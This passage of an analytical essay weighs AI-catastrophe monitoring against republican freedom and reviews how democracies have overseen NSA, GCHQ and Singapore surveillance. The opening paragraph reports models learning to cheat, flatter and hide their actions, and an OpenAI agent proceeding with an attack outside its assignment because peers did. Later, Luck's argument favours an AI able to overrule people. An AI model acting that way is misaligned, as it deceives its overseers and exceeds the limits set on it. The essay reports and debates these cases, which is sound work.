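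Acemoglu attributes the break-ins to "distorted intelligence". Developers train models to score well on crude measures, such as how many tasks they complete or whether users approve of their answers, and the models learn to cheat, flatter and hide what they are doing. He cites the reasoning of an OpenAI agent that recognized an attack was outside its assignment but went ahead because the task was otherwise impossible and its "peers" were doing it. He compares such models to cars with impressive engines but faulty steering and brakes. He wants developers to use simpler measures that are harder to game, and to confine models to well-defined fields such as legal work.

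In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) objects that an AI system could be both superintelligent and distorted, and that AI safety researchers have long worried about this combination. He is right that Acemoglu's distinction doesn't remove the danger. A system that pursues a badly chosen goal becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, whether or not we call its behaviour intelligent. Acemoglu had already argued that the distinction matters because it affects which dangers people should watch for and which policies they should adopt. If the fault lies in how companies train their models, governments have reason to inspect the training and restrict what the models do, but little reason to watch the public.

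Gans also dislikes the remedy of confining AI to safe fields, which he argues would slow discovery and leave experimentation to a few people. He would let people use AI freely and deal with the harm afterwards, as societies do with human misbehaviour. That seems reasonable for mistakes people can recover from, but it would be no help against a pathogen that had already killed a billion people.

His point about concentrated power is harder to answer, because someone would have to decide which uses were safe. Acemoglu thinks such decisions should not be left to experts alone. He writes in the same exchange that if AI is half as important as its developers claim, democratic institutions should decide its direction. He rejects the argument that politics has become too polarized for this, because big challenges sometimes bring societies together. He may be too hopeful about decisions that must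 be made quickly or that depend on secret information.

### Steering inventions or drawing them blind

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing which will turn out to be deadly, whereas Acemoglu thinks powerful people know roughly what they are looking for. The two views are closer than they seem, because Bostrom allows that researchers often have hints of what they will find. His principle of differential technological development, which favours protective technologies over dangerous ones, also assumes that people can influence the direction of research.

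They differ more over how much steering can achieve. Suppose there are 40 risky research projects every decade, each with a 1 per cent chance of producing a catastrophic invention. The chance of at least one such invention in a decade is about 33 per cent. If governments redirect three-quarters of the projects to something harmless, the chance falls to about 10 per cent per decade, but the cumulative chance still reaches about 33 per cent after four decades. For jobs, by contrast, redirecting three-quarters of investment would probably bring much of the benefit Acemoglu wants, because a few companies that went on automating would not undo what the others had done.

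Steering also requires much of what Bostrom says the world lacks. States must be able to tax and restrain huge companies, and rival states must cooperate or at least not exploit one another's restraint. When Cowen suggested that cheap open models would keep AI from concentrating power, Acemoglu put the chance that the makers of the most general models won't capture most of the gains at roughly 30 per cent, a number he admitted making up. He cited the competition between China and the United States and the enormous valuations of AI companies as signs that governments and investors expect a few winners.

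Even so, the state capacity Acemoglu asks for is much less dangerous to liberty than Bostrom's. A government can tax advertising or subsidize better tools for nurses without knowing what anyone said at a political meeting. This is a good reason to try steering first, even though steering cannot guarantee that nobody will invent something catastrophic.

However, his preference for many specialized models over a few general ones could make monitoring harder. Inspectors can watch AI development today partly because so few companies lead it. If thousands of organizations each trained their own models, inspectors would have far more places to visit. Most of those models, such as one specialized in contract law, would probably be harmless, but a virology model might help someone make a virus, and inspectors would still need a way to find out who was building one.

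## Freedom as non-domination and the well-meaning watcher

The inspectors looking for that virus might be honest, competent and interested in nothing else. On the everyday view of freedom, the people they leave alone lose some privacy at most. But republican political philosophers (the name has nothing to do with the American party) think people lose freedom as soon as someone gains unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. If these philosophers are right, a monitoring system could take away people's freedom even if it made no mistakes.

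### The kindly master

A slave could have a kind master who never beats him or gives him orders, and who lets him work, marry and travel as he likes. Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* is the best-known account of freedom as non-interference, on which people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want. By that standard, this slave is about as free as anyone. Republican philosophers call him unfree because everything he does depends on his master's continued goodwill. Philip Pettit has done more than any other living philosopher to develop this view. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he takes freedom to mean not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other".

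Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines domination as the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices another person is in a position to make, and the greater that capacity, the greater the domination. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interferer to respect the other person's interests as that person sees them. A kindly master therefore dominates his slaves even if he never interferes with them. A law can restrict people's choices without dominating them if lawmakers are accountable to the people who live under it.

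The idea is much older than Pettit. In an interview with Marshall, the historian Quentin Skinner traces it to Roman law, which contrasted free people with slaves, who were in someone else's power. The historian Tacitus could therefore describe Rome's senators, some of the most eminent men in the empire, as living in servitude under the emperor Tiberius.

Thomas Hobbes still accepted this view in 1640. He argued that people who want peace must give up their freedom and submit to an absolute ruler. By 1642 he had changed his mind about what freedom is. He now held that only external obstacles take it away, so people who obey a ruler out of fear still obey freely and lose no freedom by submitting. Defenders of a powerful surveillance system can likewise either admit that it takes away freedom and argue that safety justifies the loss, or deny that any freedom is lost.

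Acemoglu and Robinson's own definition of liberty implies that a state does not become a shackled Leviathan just by behaving well. In the first chapter of *The Narrow Corridor*, they define liberty as the absence of "dominance", their word for domination, and quote Pettit at length. Pettit's examples include a wife whose husband can beat her at will and an employee who dares not complain. Acemoglu and Robinson add that the violence may be, in economists' terms, "off the equilibrium path", meaning that it never happens because the victim always does what is needed to avoid it. The victim's life may be almost as bad as if it did happen.

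### The objection step by step

The republican objection to a well-meaning watcher runs as follows:

1. A system that can prevent catastrophes gives the people who run it the power to interfere with everyone it watches.
2. Anyone who has the power to interfere with other people dominates them, unless they control how he uses it.
3. The watchers' good intentions do not give the people they watch any control, and neither does their using the power rarely or never.
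4. Domination takes away freedom.
5. Therefore a benevolent system, or one on standby, already takes away the freedom of the people it covers, unless they control it.

Skinner made much the same argument in 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures. William Hague, then Britain's foreign secretary, had told the House of Commons that people who had done nothing wrong had nothing to fear. Skinner replied that to be free, people need to be safe from the possibility of interference as well as interference itself. He thought critics of surveillance talked too much about privacy. An official who reads someone's email violates her privacy, but in his view officials' power to read it takes away some of her liberty even if they never use it.

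The step most open to doubt is the claim that watching people gives power over them. A birdwatcher who sees his neighbour through binoculars can't do much with what he learns, but a government can because it has police. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon includes its own inspectors and drones. But a register of AI chips contains almost no information about most people, so it gives officials little power over them.

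On Pettit's account, the operators of a surveillance network could dominate people even while its cameras were switched off. He counts only a capacity that is more or less ready to use, so having plans for a Panopticon would not be enough, but having a finished network that needed only an order to start would be. Bostrom's standby system is meant to be ready, so the better it did its job, the more power its operators would have over everyone else.

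### Privacy protections in the Panopticon

Hiding faces and names with software and supervising the officers would make Bostrom's Panopticon much less unpleasant and make it harder for an officer to act on a private grudge.

However, somebody has to decide when an investigation needs a name, what counts as suspicious and what happens to an officer who breaks the rules. In Bostrom's description, the people wearing the tags do not choose who decides. They are like slaves whose owner hires supervisors to stop his overseers from beating anyone, which makes them better off but does not free them. The version in which randomly chosen citizens decide which recordings reach the authorities is better because it gives the wearers some control, though those citizens still would not decide what the software looked for.

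Bostrom expects people who think everything they do is on record to become more guarded and conventional. Skinner points out that people who define freedom as non-interference should also count this as a loss of freedom, because those who keep quiet for fear of what might happen are limiting their own speech.

The disagreement is sharper over a system on standby. Bostrom's main worry about such a system is that a later ruler might abuse it. Republicans would say that the people it covered lost freedom as soon as it was ready, and that a low estimated chance of abuse would not restore any of it.

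### A guardian that nobody could dismiss

Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a better watcher, such as an AI system that nobody could bribe or frighten, would not solve the problem. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers took control, people might survive as their pets, "if we're lucky". Researchers have since tried to work out how to make a superintelligence that would look after human interests. Sparrow thinks that even if they succeeded, people would be no freer than a dog whose kind owner lets it roam the house.

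Sparrow argues that a government answers to its citizens ultimately because they could overthrow it. Most people who write about superintelligence assume that nobody could overthrow one, so it would not answer to people in this way, even if it asked them what they wanted and then did it, as a good civil service does. If it had a permanent desire to serve people, it would never harm them, but only because it did not want to. Their freedom would be safe only if it could not act against their interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a system, and he worries that making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake about what those interests were.

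Sparrow's argument counts against putting an incorruptible AI in charge of the Panopticon, since citizens can at least dismiss a corrupt official. But it also supports some monitoring. If a superintelligence would dominate everyone however kind it was, then preventing companies from building one protects freedom. He says that a real risk of superintelligence would be a strong reason to halt the research leading to it. To enforce a halt, governments would have to watch at least the largest data centres.

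Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's reasoning would also give people a reason to hope that God does not exist, since a perfectly good God could interfere with anyone and nobody could stop him. Luck imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to wipe out every alien civilization that might threaten its luxuries. An AI that could never act against human interests would have to let this happen, but one that could overrule people would prevent it. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which allows for a dominator who interferes only when it is right to. If nothing else would stop a terrorist group from committing an atrocity, arguably someone should dominate that group.

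Luck admits that domination reduces freedom, so he is arguing, as Hobbes did in 1640, that something else can matter more. He is probably right about that, but his terrorist example justifies power only over terrorists, and the Panopticon would put 8 billion people under that power to find perhaps 8,000. His argument also needs a dominator with the right motives. Luck isn't particularly confident that even a friendly superintelligence would have them, and there is less reason to be confident that every future head of a surveillance agency would.

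### Plotters dominate people too

A better reply uses the republicans' own theory against them. Acemoglu and Robinson write that liberty needs an end to dominance "whatever its source", and Pettit wants the state to protect people from private power as well as from its own. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, anyone with glass, metal and a battery could destroy a city, so city dwellers would all live at one another's mercy. They would dominate one another even though nearly all of them were peaceful, because a kindly neighbour with a bomb has the same sort of power as a kindly master. The law normally protects people from dangerous neighbours by threatening punishment, but that does not deter the apocalyptic residual. If a state took away everyone's bombs, city dwellers would be dominated by the state instead of by millions of their neighbours.

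Pettit holds that freedom from domination varies in both intensity and extent. A state with a Panopticon would have power over more of people's lives than a neighbour with a bomb. The neighbour can threaten to kill them, but he doesn't know what they say at home. The state would know, and could interfere with them in small ways as well as large ones. Still, if nuclear bombs were easy to make, people would have so little freedom left that they would probably be better off accepting the state's power.

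This case is harder to make for a system built against inventions that nobody has made yet. The finished surveillance system dominates everyone it covers, even if nobody has yet discovered the easy bomb and so nobody can use it to dominate anyone. The system's defenders could count the domination it might prevent later, but that would mean weighing probabilities, and republicans deny that a low probability of abuse makes the watchers' power acceptable.

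The reply works best where private power already exists. In *Freedom, Silent Power and the Role of an Historian*, a later interview with Skinner, Biały points out that data collection gives "silent power" to more than governments. If Sparrow is right, a company close to building a superintelligence is close to gaining power over everyone. Inspecting its data centres could prevent a great deal of domination while giving officials little new power over ordinary people.

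### What popular control would require

Republicans accept that interference need not dominate people if they control it. Pettit gives the example of someone who wants to drink less and hands a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard, telling him to return it only with a day's notice. If the drinker asks for the key tonight and the friend refuses, the friend interferes, but on terms the drinker set.

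In 1997 Pettit mainly asked whether people in power had to track the interests of those they affected. By *On the People's Terms* (2012), he mainly asked whether the people affected controlled the interference. Dzoba explains in *Guarding Against Imperium* that Pettit introduced "counter-control" to meet criticisms from liberal theorists. A guardian whose design guarantees that it serves people's interests might meet the earlier standard, but it would fail the later one if the people it watched had no control over it.

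A state cannot take separate instructions from each citizen, because anyone plotting a catastrophe would tell it to leave them alone. Pettit therefore asks for a system in which everyone has an equal share of control, and he suggests several ways to tell whether people have that share.

People must be able to contest what the state does. In *Republicanism*, Philip Pettit writes that every interest and idea guiding a state must be open to challenge "from every corner of the society". William Smith applies this to the police in *Republican Policing*, basing their legitimacy on people's means of contesting arbitrary interference rather than on people's consent. Hearing challenges need not be expensive, even on a huge scale. In the earlier example, the Panopticon wrongly flagged 800,000 people a year. If each case took ten hours to hear and each adjudicator worked 1,600 hours a year, 5,000 adjudicators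 could hear every case in the world. Secrecy is a greater obstacle than expense, because people can't contest a decision they never hear about.

Another of Pettit's tests is whether people who lose out from a decision can blame tough luck rather than ill will. If false alarms fell on people at random, everyone in the example would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving one each year. But suppose half of them fell on a minority that made up 5 per cent of the population. Its members would have a 1 in 1,000 chance, 19 times the chance for everyone else. They would have good reason to suspect more than bad luck, even if the software were equally accurate about everyone else.

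People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow notes that the test relies on people usually knowing who has power over them. Secret surveillance makes the test unreliable. Before June 2013, most Americans could have looked an official of the National Security Agency in the eye, because they did not know that the agency was collecting their phone records.

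Pettit's hardest condition is that people's control must not depend on the government's willingness to go along with it. Elections and courts could give people a say over a Panopticon, but a government that used it to find and stop every organized opponent could ignore both. If it obeyed them only by choice, the whole population would be in the position of the kindly master's slave. Hoye and Monaghan, whose article IEET summarizes, think non-domination is a better explanation than liberal theories of how surveillance threatens freedom. But they argue that surveillance has outgrown the institutions republicans traditionally relied on to control power.

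Skinner's conditions are easier to meet. He says that freedom "can be guaranteed only where there is no surveillance", but concedes in the same answer that security may require some. He would then require that people know in advance exactly which activities the state is watching, why, and what penalties they might face. The agencies would also have to answer to Parliament, not only to the government of the day. His first statement goes further than his theory, because he objects to arbitrary power, and surveillance that really answered to the people under it would not be arbitrary. But even his milder conditions would be hard to meet in a search for weapons that nobody has invented yet, as would the Bill of Rights' requirement for warrants.

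### Whether only the odds matter

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend freedom as non-interference, think republicans attach too much importance to power that nobody uses. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could easily rule his neighbours but only wants to live quietly alone. Kramer thinks the giant's presence hardly reduces their freedom if he is extremely unlikely to interfere with them. On this view, people's freedom depends on the probability of interference.

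Pettit objects that a slave could then make himself freer by flattering his master. Carter and Kramer answer this well by pointing out that a slave who has to flatter his master can no longer both speak his mind and be left in peace, which they count as a loss of freedom. They would say the same about someone who kept quiet because of a camera. So they disagree with Pettit mostly about watchers who would leave people alone whatever they said or did.

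Few governments could promise that for long. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a government willing to abuse a standby system comes to power, the chance that this happens at least once in fifty years is about 40 per cent. People who care only about the probability of interference should therefore worry about such a system too. But unlike strict republicans, they can accept it if the catastrophe it might prevent is likely enough and bad enough.

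The two views also treat a good record differently. Nielsen was encouraged by the restraint of Apple and the National Security Agency. For Carter and Kramer, that restraint is evidence because it may show that future abuse is unlikely, while for Pettit it shows only that the master has been kind so far. Carter and Kramer's approach is more useful for deciding how much risk to accept. But outsiders can't estimate that risk well if the watchers control all the evidence about their own behaviour, so anyone who takes this approach also has reason to demand some of the control over them that Pettit wants.

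### Whether any state could meet the standard

Republicans may be asking for something no state could provide. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that people can be free from domination by their government only if they have the power to resist it. But a people with that much power could also dominate any individual. Niko Kolodny has raised similar doubts. In their reply to Simpson, *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit describe the alleged conflict as one between the requirement that the law robustly protect each individual from interference and the requirement that the people, acting as a team, control the state that makes the law.

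Simpson's argument is more of a problem for someone who expects domination to disappear completely than for someone who wants to reduce it. Large crowds have sometimes brought down governments, but it is hard to assemble one to torment a single person who has done nothing to provoke it. Mobs have done this, but most people in a country with working courts are fairly safe from it.

Surveillance would make Simpson's problem worse. A majority in control of a Panopticon could persecute someone without a crowd. It could elect a government that changed what the software looked for, and the police would act on the results. Popular control would then protect the majority from the watchers, but not minorities from the majority. People would be safer if they could stop the system but could not choose its targets. A trial jury has roughly this power, since it can acquit a defendant but cannot decide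 whom to prosecute.

### Monitoring that people can contest

The republican objection rules out only monitoring that people cannot contest or stop, however well-meaning the watchers are. Checks on who buys DNA could pass most of Pettit's tests. Customers would know about the rule, a company that refused an order could give its reasons, and voters could campaign to repeal the law without fearing that officials would use their DNA orders to stop them. Inspections of large data centres could pass too, provided officials could not use them to shut down their opponents' computers.

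The full Panopticon would almost certainly fail the test of non-domination, even with good courts and privacy software, because people could stop it only if its operators let them. Its defenders could still argue, as Hobbes did, that the loss of freedom is worth it. If the alternative were a billion deaths, many republicans would probably agree. But they would count their freedom as lost from the day they were subject to a working system, which might then spend decades guarding against a weapon that nobody ever invented.

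A worldwide system run by one superpower would fail the standard of non-domination even if that country's voters controlled it perfectly, since people elsewhere would have no vote. Skinner notes that, for Machiavelli, a people could lose its freedom to a foreign power as well as to its own prince.

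## What happened when democracies tried to bind surveillance

Several democracies have let their security agencies collect records about millions of people not suspected of any crime, and have relied on judges, legislators and watchdogs to keep those agencies within the law. These programmes are less powerful than Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, but they provide the best evidence on whether a society can control the agencies that monitor it.

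### Phone records and section 215

After the September 2001 attacks killed almost 3,000 people in the United States, President George W. Bush secretly authorized new domestic surveillance, under which the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone had said. From 2006 the NSA relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that everyone's records were relevant because some of them might lead to a terrorist.

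The programme formally had several overseers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and at that time heard almost only from the government, renewed its approval about every 90 days. Before anyone searched the records for a number, one of 22 designated NSA officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that the number was linked to terrorism, according to Intelligence Community News' *Privacy Board releases its 234-page report, with a dozen specific recommendations*. Congress had also created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), but the board had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, according to its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014).

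Some legislators knew about the programme but could not tell the public because it was classified. At an open hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was untrue, but the public found out only three months later, when *The Guardian* published the first of Edward Snowden's documents.

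Thirteen senators then asked PCLOB for a report that the public could read. In January 2014, a majority of the board concluded that section 215 had never authorized the programme and recommended ending it. The board, which had received classified briefings, found no case of a threat to the United States in which the phone records "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". The nearest to a success was the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab but was not planning an attack.

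A federal appeals court also found the programme unlawful in May 2015. The following month Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which PCLOB credits with ending the programme. Under the act, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain only those connected to a suspect. The NSA shut down this narrower programme in 2019, after it had cost about $100 million and produced very little. Congress let the enlarged version of section 215 expire in 2020.

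This did reduce the state's power, but it came fourteen years after the collection began, and neither the court nor Congress had initiated the change. Internal checks were also slow. The FBI used section 215 for its own investigations, and Common Dreams (2015) reported that the Justice Department's inspector general had found that the bureau went seven years without the privacy procedures the law required.

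### Searches of Americans' messages under section 702

Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant. If an American writes to one of those foreigners, the agencies collect that message too. FBI staff can then search part of the collection for an American's name, phone number or email address, also without a warrant.

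PCLOB said in 2014 that the programme would be a "relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent", because it cannot follow everything an American writes. Even so, FBI staff improperly searched for people involved in the 2020 racial justice protests and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. A coalition of advocacy groups, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, says they also improperly searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, as well as journalists and members of Congress. The surveillance court found tens of thousands of improper searches in 2017 and 2018 alone, according to Engadget's *Congress lets decades-old spying law lapse amid Trump's controversial DNI nomination*.

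Nobody has a complete yearly count of improper searches, because until 2024 auditors checked only samples. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) gives the total number of searches for Americans, both proper and improper, for reporting years that start in December.

| Period | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 3,171,012 |
| Second half of 2021 | 223,041 |
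| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The first figure is misleading, because one FBI employee ran most of those searches in a few large batches while looking for possible victims of Russian hackers. But a change to the default settings in mid-2021 also helped. Until then, the FBI's software searched the section 702 messages unless the user remembered to exclude them. Afterwards, users had to choose to include them.

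Congress wrote this setting into law in April 2024, when it renewed section 702 for two years. It also required that each search for an American have a written reason and advance approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and that the Justice Department audit the search within 180 days. An amendment to require a warrant failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote. The same law enlarged the programme by allowing collection about the international drug trade and compelling more kinds of company to help.

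In the first year under the new rules, auditors found that 98.66 per cent of the FBI's searches for Americans complied. If the rate was the same throughout 2025, about 100 of that year's searches broke a rule. Seven FBI auditors now review every search for an American, about 20 each per week. This became practical only because the FBI searched so much less than in 2021, when each auditor would have had more than 9,000 searches a week to review.

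The audits also missed one type of search. Since 2014, a menu in one FBI system had let users pick out a particular person's messages from the results of an earlier search. Justice Department reviewers noticed in August 2024 that this might count as a new search, and six months later they decided it did. Until then, the FBI had not recorded these searches, asked for reasons or required approval. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, therefore argues that nobody can know how many searches the FBI made in 2024 or how many were proper.

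PCLOB's staff think the harm was probably small, because the menu nearly always showed messages that the first search had already found. That is a reasonable judgment about how much additional information officials saw. But the rules exist to stop officials from singling out an American without a good reason, and they could use the menu to do that without leaving a record.

A similar problem came up in 2026. According to Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, which reposts a WIRED report, the surveillance court objected in March to search filters that bypassed the required approvals and records, but approved another year of surveillance. The government's own deadline for releasing the ruling passed in September. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* accuses officials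 of breaking the law to hide misconduct. Outsiders can't judge how serious the misconduct was without reading the ruling. Meanwhile, the FBI director has been telling Congress that the bureau's searches are over 99 per cent compliant.

### A law that expired and surveillance that continued

Section 702 has always had an expiry date, which is meant to make the agencies justify it to Congress every few years. It was due to lapse in April 2026. President Trump wanted an 18-month renewal without changes, but about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats in blocking it, and Congress passed only a ten-day extension (*Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

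In June the law expired for the first time. Engadget reports that Congress had been close to a three-year renewal until Trump chose Bill Pulte, a political ally with no intelligence experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats feared that Pulte would use the information against Trump's opponents. Trump then nominated someone else, but a last attempt at a short extension failed in the House 198 to 218, according to LEX 18's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*.

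Legislators declined to renew Section 702 because they did not trust the person who would hold the power, which looks like the shackles working. Yet the surveillance continued, because the court's approval in March was valid for a year even if the law expired. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a newsletter that cites *The Intercept*, puts the end of that period at 17 March 2027. It also relays testimony from Jay Clayton, by then the director of national intelligence, that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection. In November some senators hoped to attach a renewal to a larger bill, which would spare them a separate vote on warrants.

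The expiry date still gave Congress a strong bargaining position, and Congress would have won few of the 2024 reforms without that date. But an expiry date may not end a surveillance programme on time if permissions that officials obtained the month before remain valid.

### The watchdog without a quorum

By law, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has five members, no more than three from one party, and needs three to conduct business. In January 2025 the Trump administration asked its three Democratic members to resign and dismissed those who refused. Only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained, so the board lacked a quorum.

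Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that Trump had broken the law and ordered their reinstatement (JURIST, *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired*, 2025). The D.C. Circuit appeals court (2025) put his order on hold. It then paused the case to wait for the Supreme Court's decision on a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025).

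That decision came in mid-2026 and widened the president's power to remove officials, with few exceptions (Scripps News, *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*). LeBlanc and Felten's lawyer argued before the D.C. Circuit in November that Congress had meant their board to be independent of the president (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). Even if they win, the board will have lacked a quorum for nearly two years, including the months when Congress was deciding whether to renew section 702.

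PCLOB's 2026 report on section 702, written by its staff and issued without a board vote, came out during that debate. The staff praised the programme and approved of the reforms, but worried that the FBI might now be searching too little. The Justice Department had suggested to them that paperwork, frequent audits and fear of punishment for honest mistakes might be discouraging FBI staff from searching, but neither it nor the FBI had studied the causes systematically. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes critics who dismiss the report as the product of one member. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, describes it as comprehensive and as evidence that the administration carried out the reforms in good faith.

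Much of the staff report is useful, and its account of better compliance matches the findings of the surveillance court and the Justice Department's inspector general. Its warning about too few searches is weaker because it rests mainly on anecdotes. The staff may still be right, but readers have less reason to trust their judgement than in 2014, when members of both parties questioned the agencies and published their disagreements. Pettit's hardest condition for popular control was that it must not depend on the government's willingness to go along with it, and a watchdog whose members the president can dismiss does not meet that condition.

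### Britain's bulk powers

Snowden's documents also showed that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was intercepting huge amounts of internet traffic from undersea cables. Government ministers, not judges, signed the warrants. Big Brother Watch and other campaign groups took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which gave its final judgment in May 2021, nearly eight years after the disclosures.

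The court found three faults. Nobody independent of the government had authorized the interception, the warrant applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts did not need prior approval within the agency for search terms linked to a particular person. The court also found too little protection for journalists' confidential material. But the judges accepted that a democracy may intercept communications in bulk if it has safeguards at every stage.

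Parliament had already replaced the law in question. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires a judicial commissioner to approve a minister's warrant before it takes effect. It also gave a clear legal basis to several bulk powers that the agencies had been using with little public knowledge. In 2016 a British tribunal ruled that the agencies had unlawfully collected data about people's communications for more than a decade, until the government admitted to it in 2015. Britain gained much better oversight, but its agencies kept nearly all their powers. In 2024 Parliament loosened the rules for some large sets of personal data.

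They kept these powers partly because there was better evidence that they were useful than there had been for collecting American phone records. David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, examined about 60 case studies in 2016. He concluded that bulk interception and two other bulk powers had proved useful, but that the case for bulk hacking was not yet proven. The agencies supplied the cases, so the cases may not be typical, but Anderson and his team had security clearance and could question the staff involved.

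The evidence for section 702 is similar. American officials credit it with helping to disrupt attacks and to locate the al-Qaida leader Ayman al-Zawahri, whom a drone strike killed in 2022. In 2025, 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing included information from it. That shows how much officials use it, but not how many attacks it prevented. PCLOB does not count section 702 as bulk collection, because analysts choose each foreign target individually. The American record therefore favours watching chosen targets over collecting everyone's records, while Anderson's review suggests that some bulk collection is useful too.

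### Singapore's contact-tracing data

In Singapore, a promise about data failed even though nobody intended to break it. In March 2020 the government launched TraceTogether, an app that used Bluetooth signals to record which users had been near one another. Ministers said the data would be used only to trace people exposed to Covid-19. By the end of the year more than 70 per cent of residents had joined, partly because they expected to need the app or a matching token to enter public places.

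In January 2021 a minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The criminal procedure code, which let the police demand almost any evidence, had always given them this power, and they had already used it in a murder case. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the app, said he had not thought of the code when he made his promise.

After a public outcry, Parliament passed a law within a month that limited police use of the data to seven kinds of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping, and made misuse a crime. But the law also gave lasting approval to police use, which the government had originally ruled out. In 2023 the government shut the programme down and deleted the data, except for the records from the murder case.

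Singapore's case is more useful as a warning about older laws than as evidence about the strength of rival parties, because the same party has won every one of the country's regular elections since 1959. A government that promised to use AI monitoring only against catastrophes would have to check every existing power that lets police, tax officials or courts demand the data.

### Buying AI to analyse what the state already has

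After the earlier American disputes over what agencies may collect and search, a newer one concerns what they may do with AI. In February 2026 the US defence department pressed Anthropic to let it use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could automatically combine these scattered records into a picture of each person's life, across the whole population. The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that a supplier should not decide how the military uses lawful tools.

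President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued. By April, a judge in California had temporarily blocked these measures, while an appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend a related order. Meanwhile, OpenAI had made its own agreement with the department and, after criticism, added wording that ruled out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

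The department has a point that elected officials, not companies, should set the limits on government. But "any lawful purpose" restrains officials very little if the law was written when nobody could analyse so much data. A company's refusal, like an official's reluctance, can give the public time to notice this, but it can't replace a law, because the government can buy from a competitor. The advocacy groups that wrote to Congress in November want legislators to require a warrant and to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain.

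### How far this record applies to catastrophes

The practices that someone eventually corrected had mostly gone on for years before the public, or even the overseers, knew about them.

| Practice | Began | Came to light | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA collection of phone records | 2001 | 2013, through a leak | 2015 |
| British collection of communications data | 2005 or earlier | 2015, when the government admitted it | 2016 |
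| Unrecorded FBI searches | 2014 | 2024, through Justice Department reviewers | 2025 |
| Police access to Singapore's tracing data | 2020 | 2021, through an answer in Parliament | 2021 |

Once people knew about the surveillance, the law or the practice changed within about two years. Democracies seem fairly good at correcting surveillance they know about and much worse at discovering it. The table may make their record look better than it is, since it cannot include abuses that nobody has discovered. Correction can also be slower when officials highly value a surveillance power, as in the long argument over section 702.

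Surveillance powers did sometimes shrink. The United States stopped collecting phone records in bulk after the program had achieved almost nothing, and Singapore gave up its contact-tracing app once the emergency behind it was over. When agencies could point to successes, legislators usually added safeguards but kept or even expanded the power. They would probably do the same with monitoring that seemed to protect people from an AI catastrophe.

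Monitoring against AI catastrophe would also be harder to evaluate. PCLOB could discredit the phone records programme because terrorism investigations were common enough to check whether the records had helped. Suppose a monitoring system guards against a catastrophe that would have a 1 per cent chance of happening each year without it. Over seven years, there would be a 93 per cent chance of no catastrophe even without the system. In that case, a useless system and a perfect one would have the same record, and a watchdog would have to judge them by tests and exercises instead.

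Ending the phone records programme also carried a limited risk. If it had let a terrorist through, the result might have been terrible, but the country would have survived and could have restored the programme. Officials guarding against a pathogen that could kill a billion people would call any such experiment unacceptable. PCLOB's staff already worry that audits and paperwork may cause the FBI to miss a threat, and this argument would be far more persuasive if one missed threat could end civilization.

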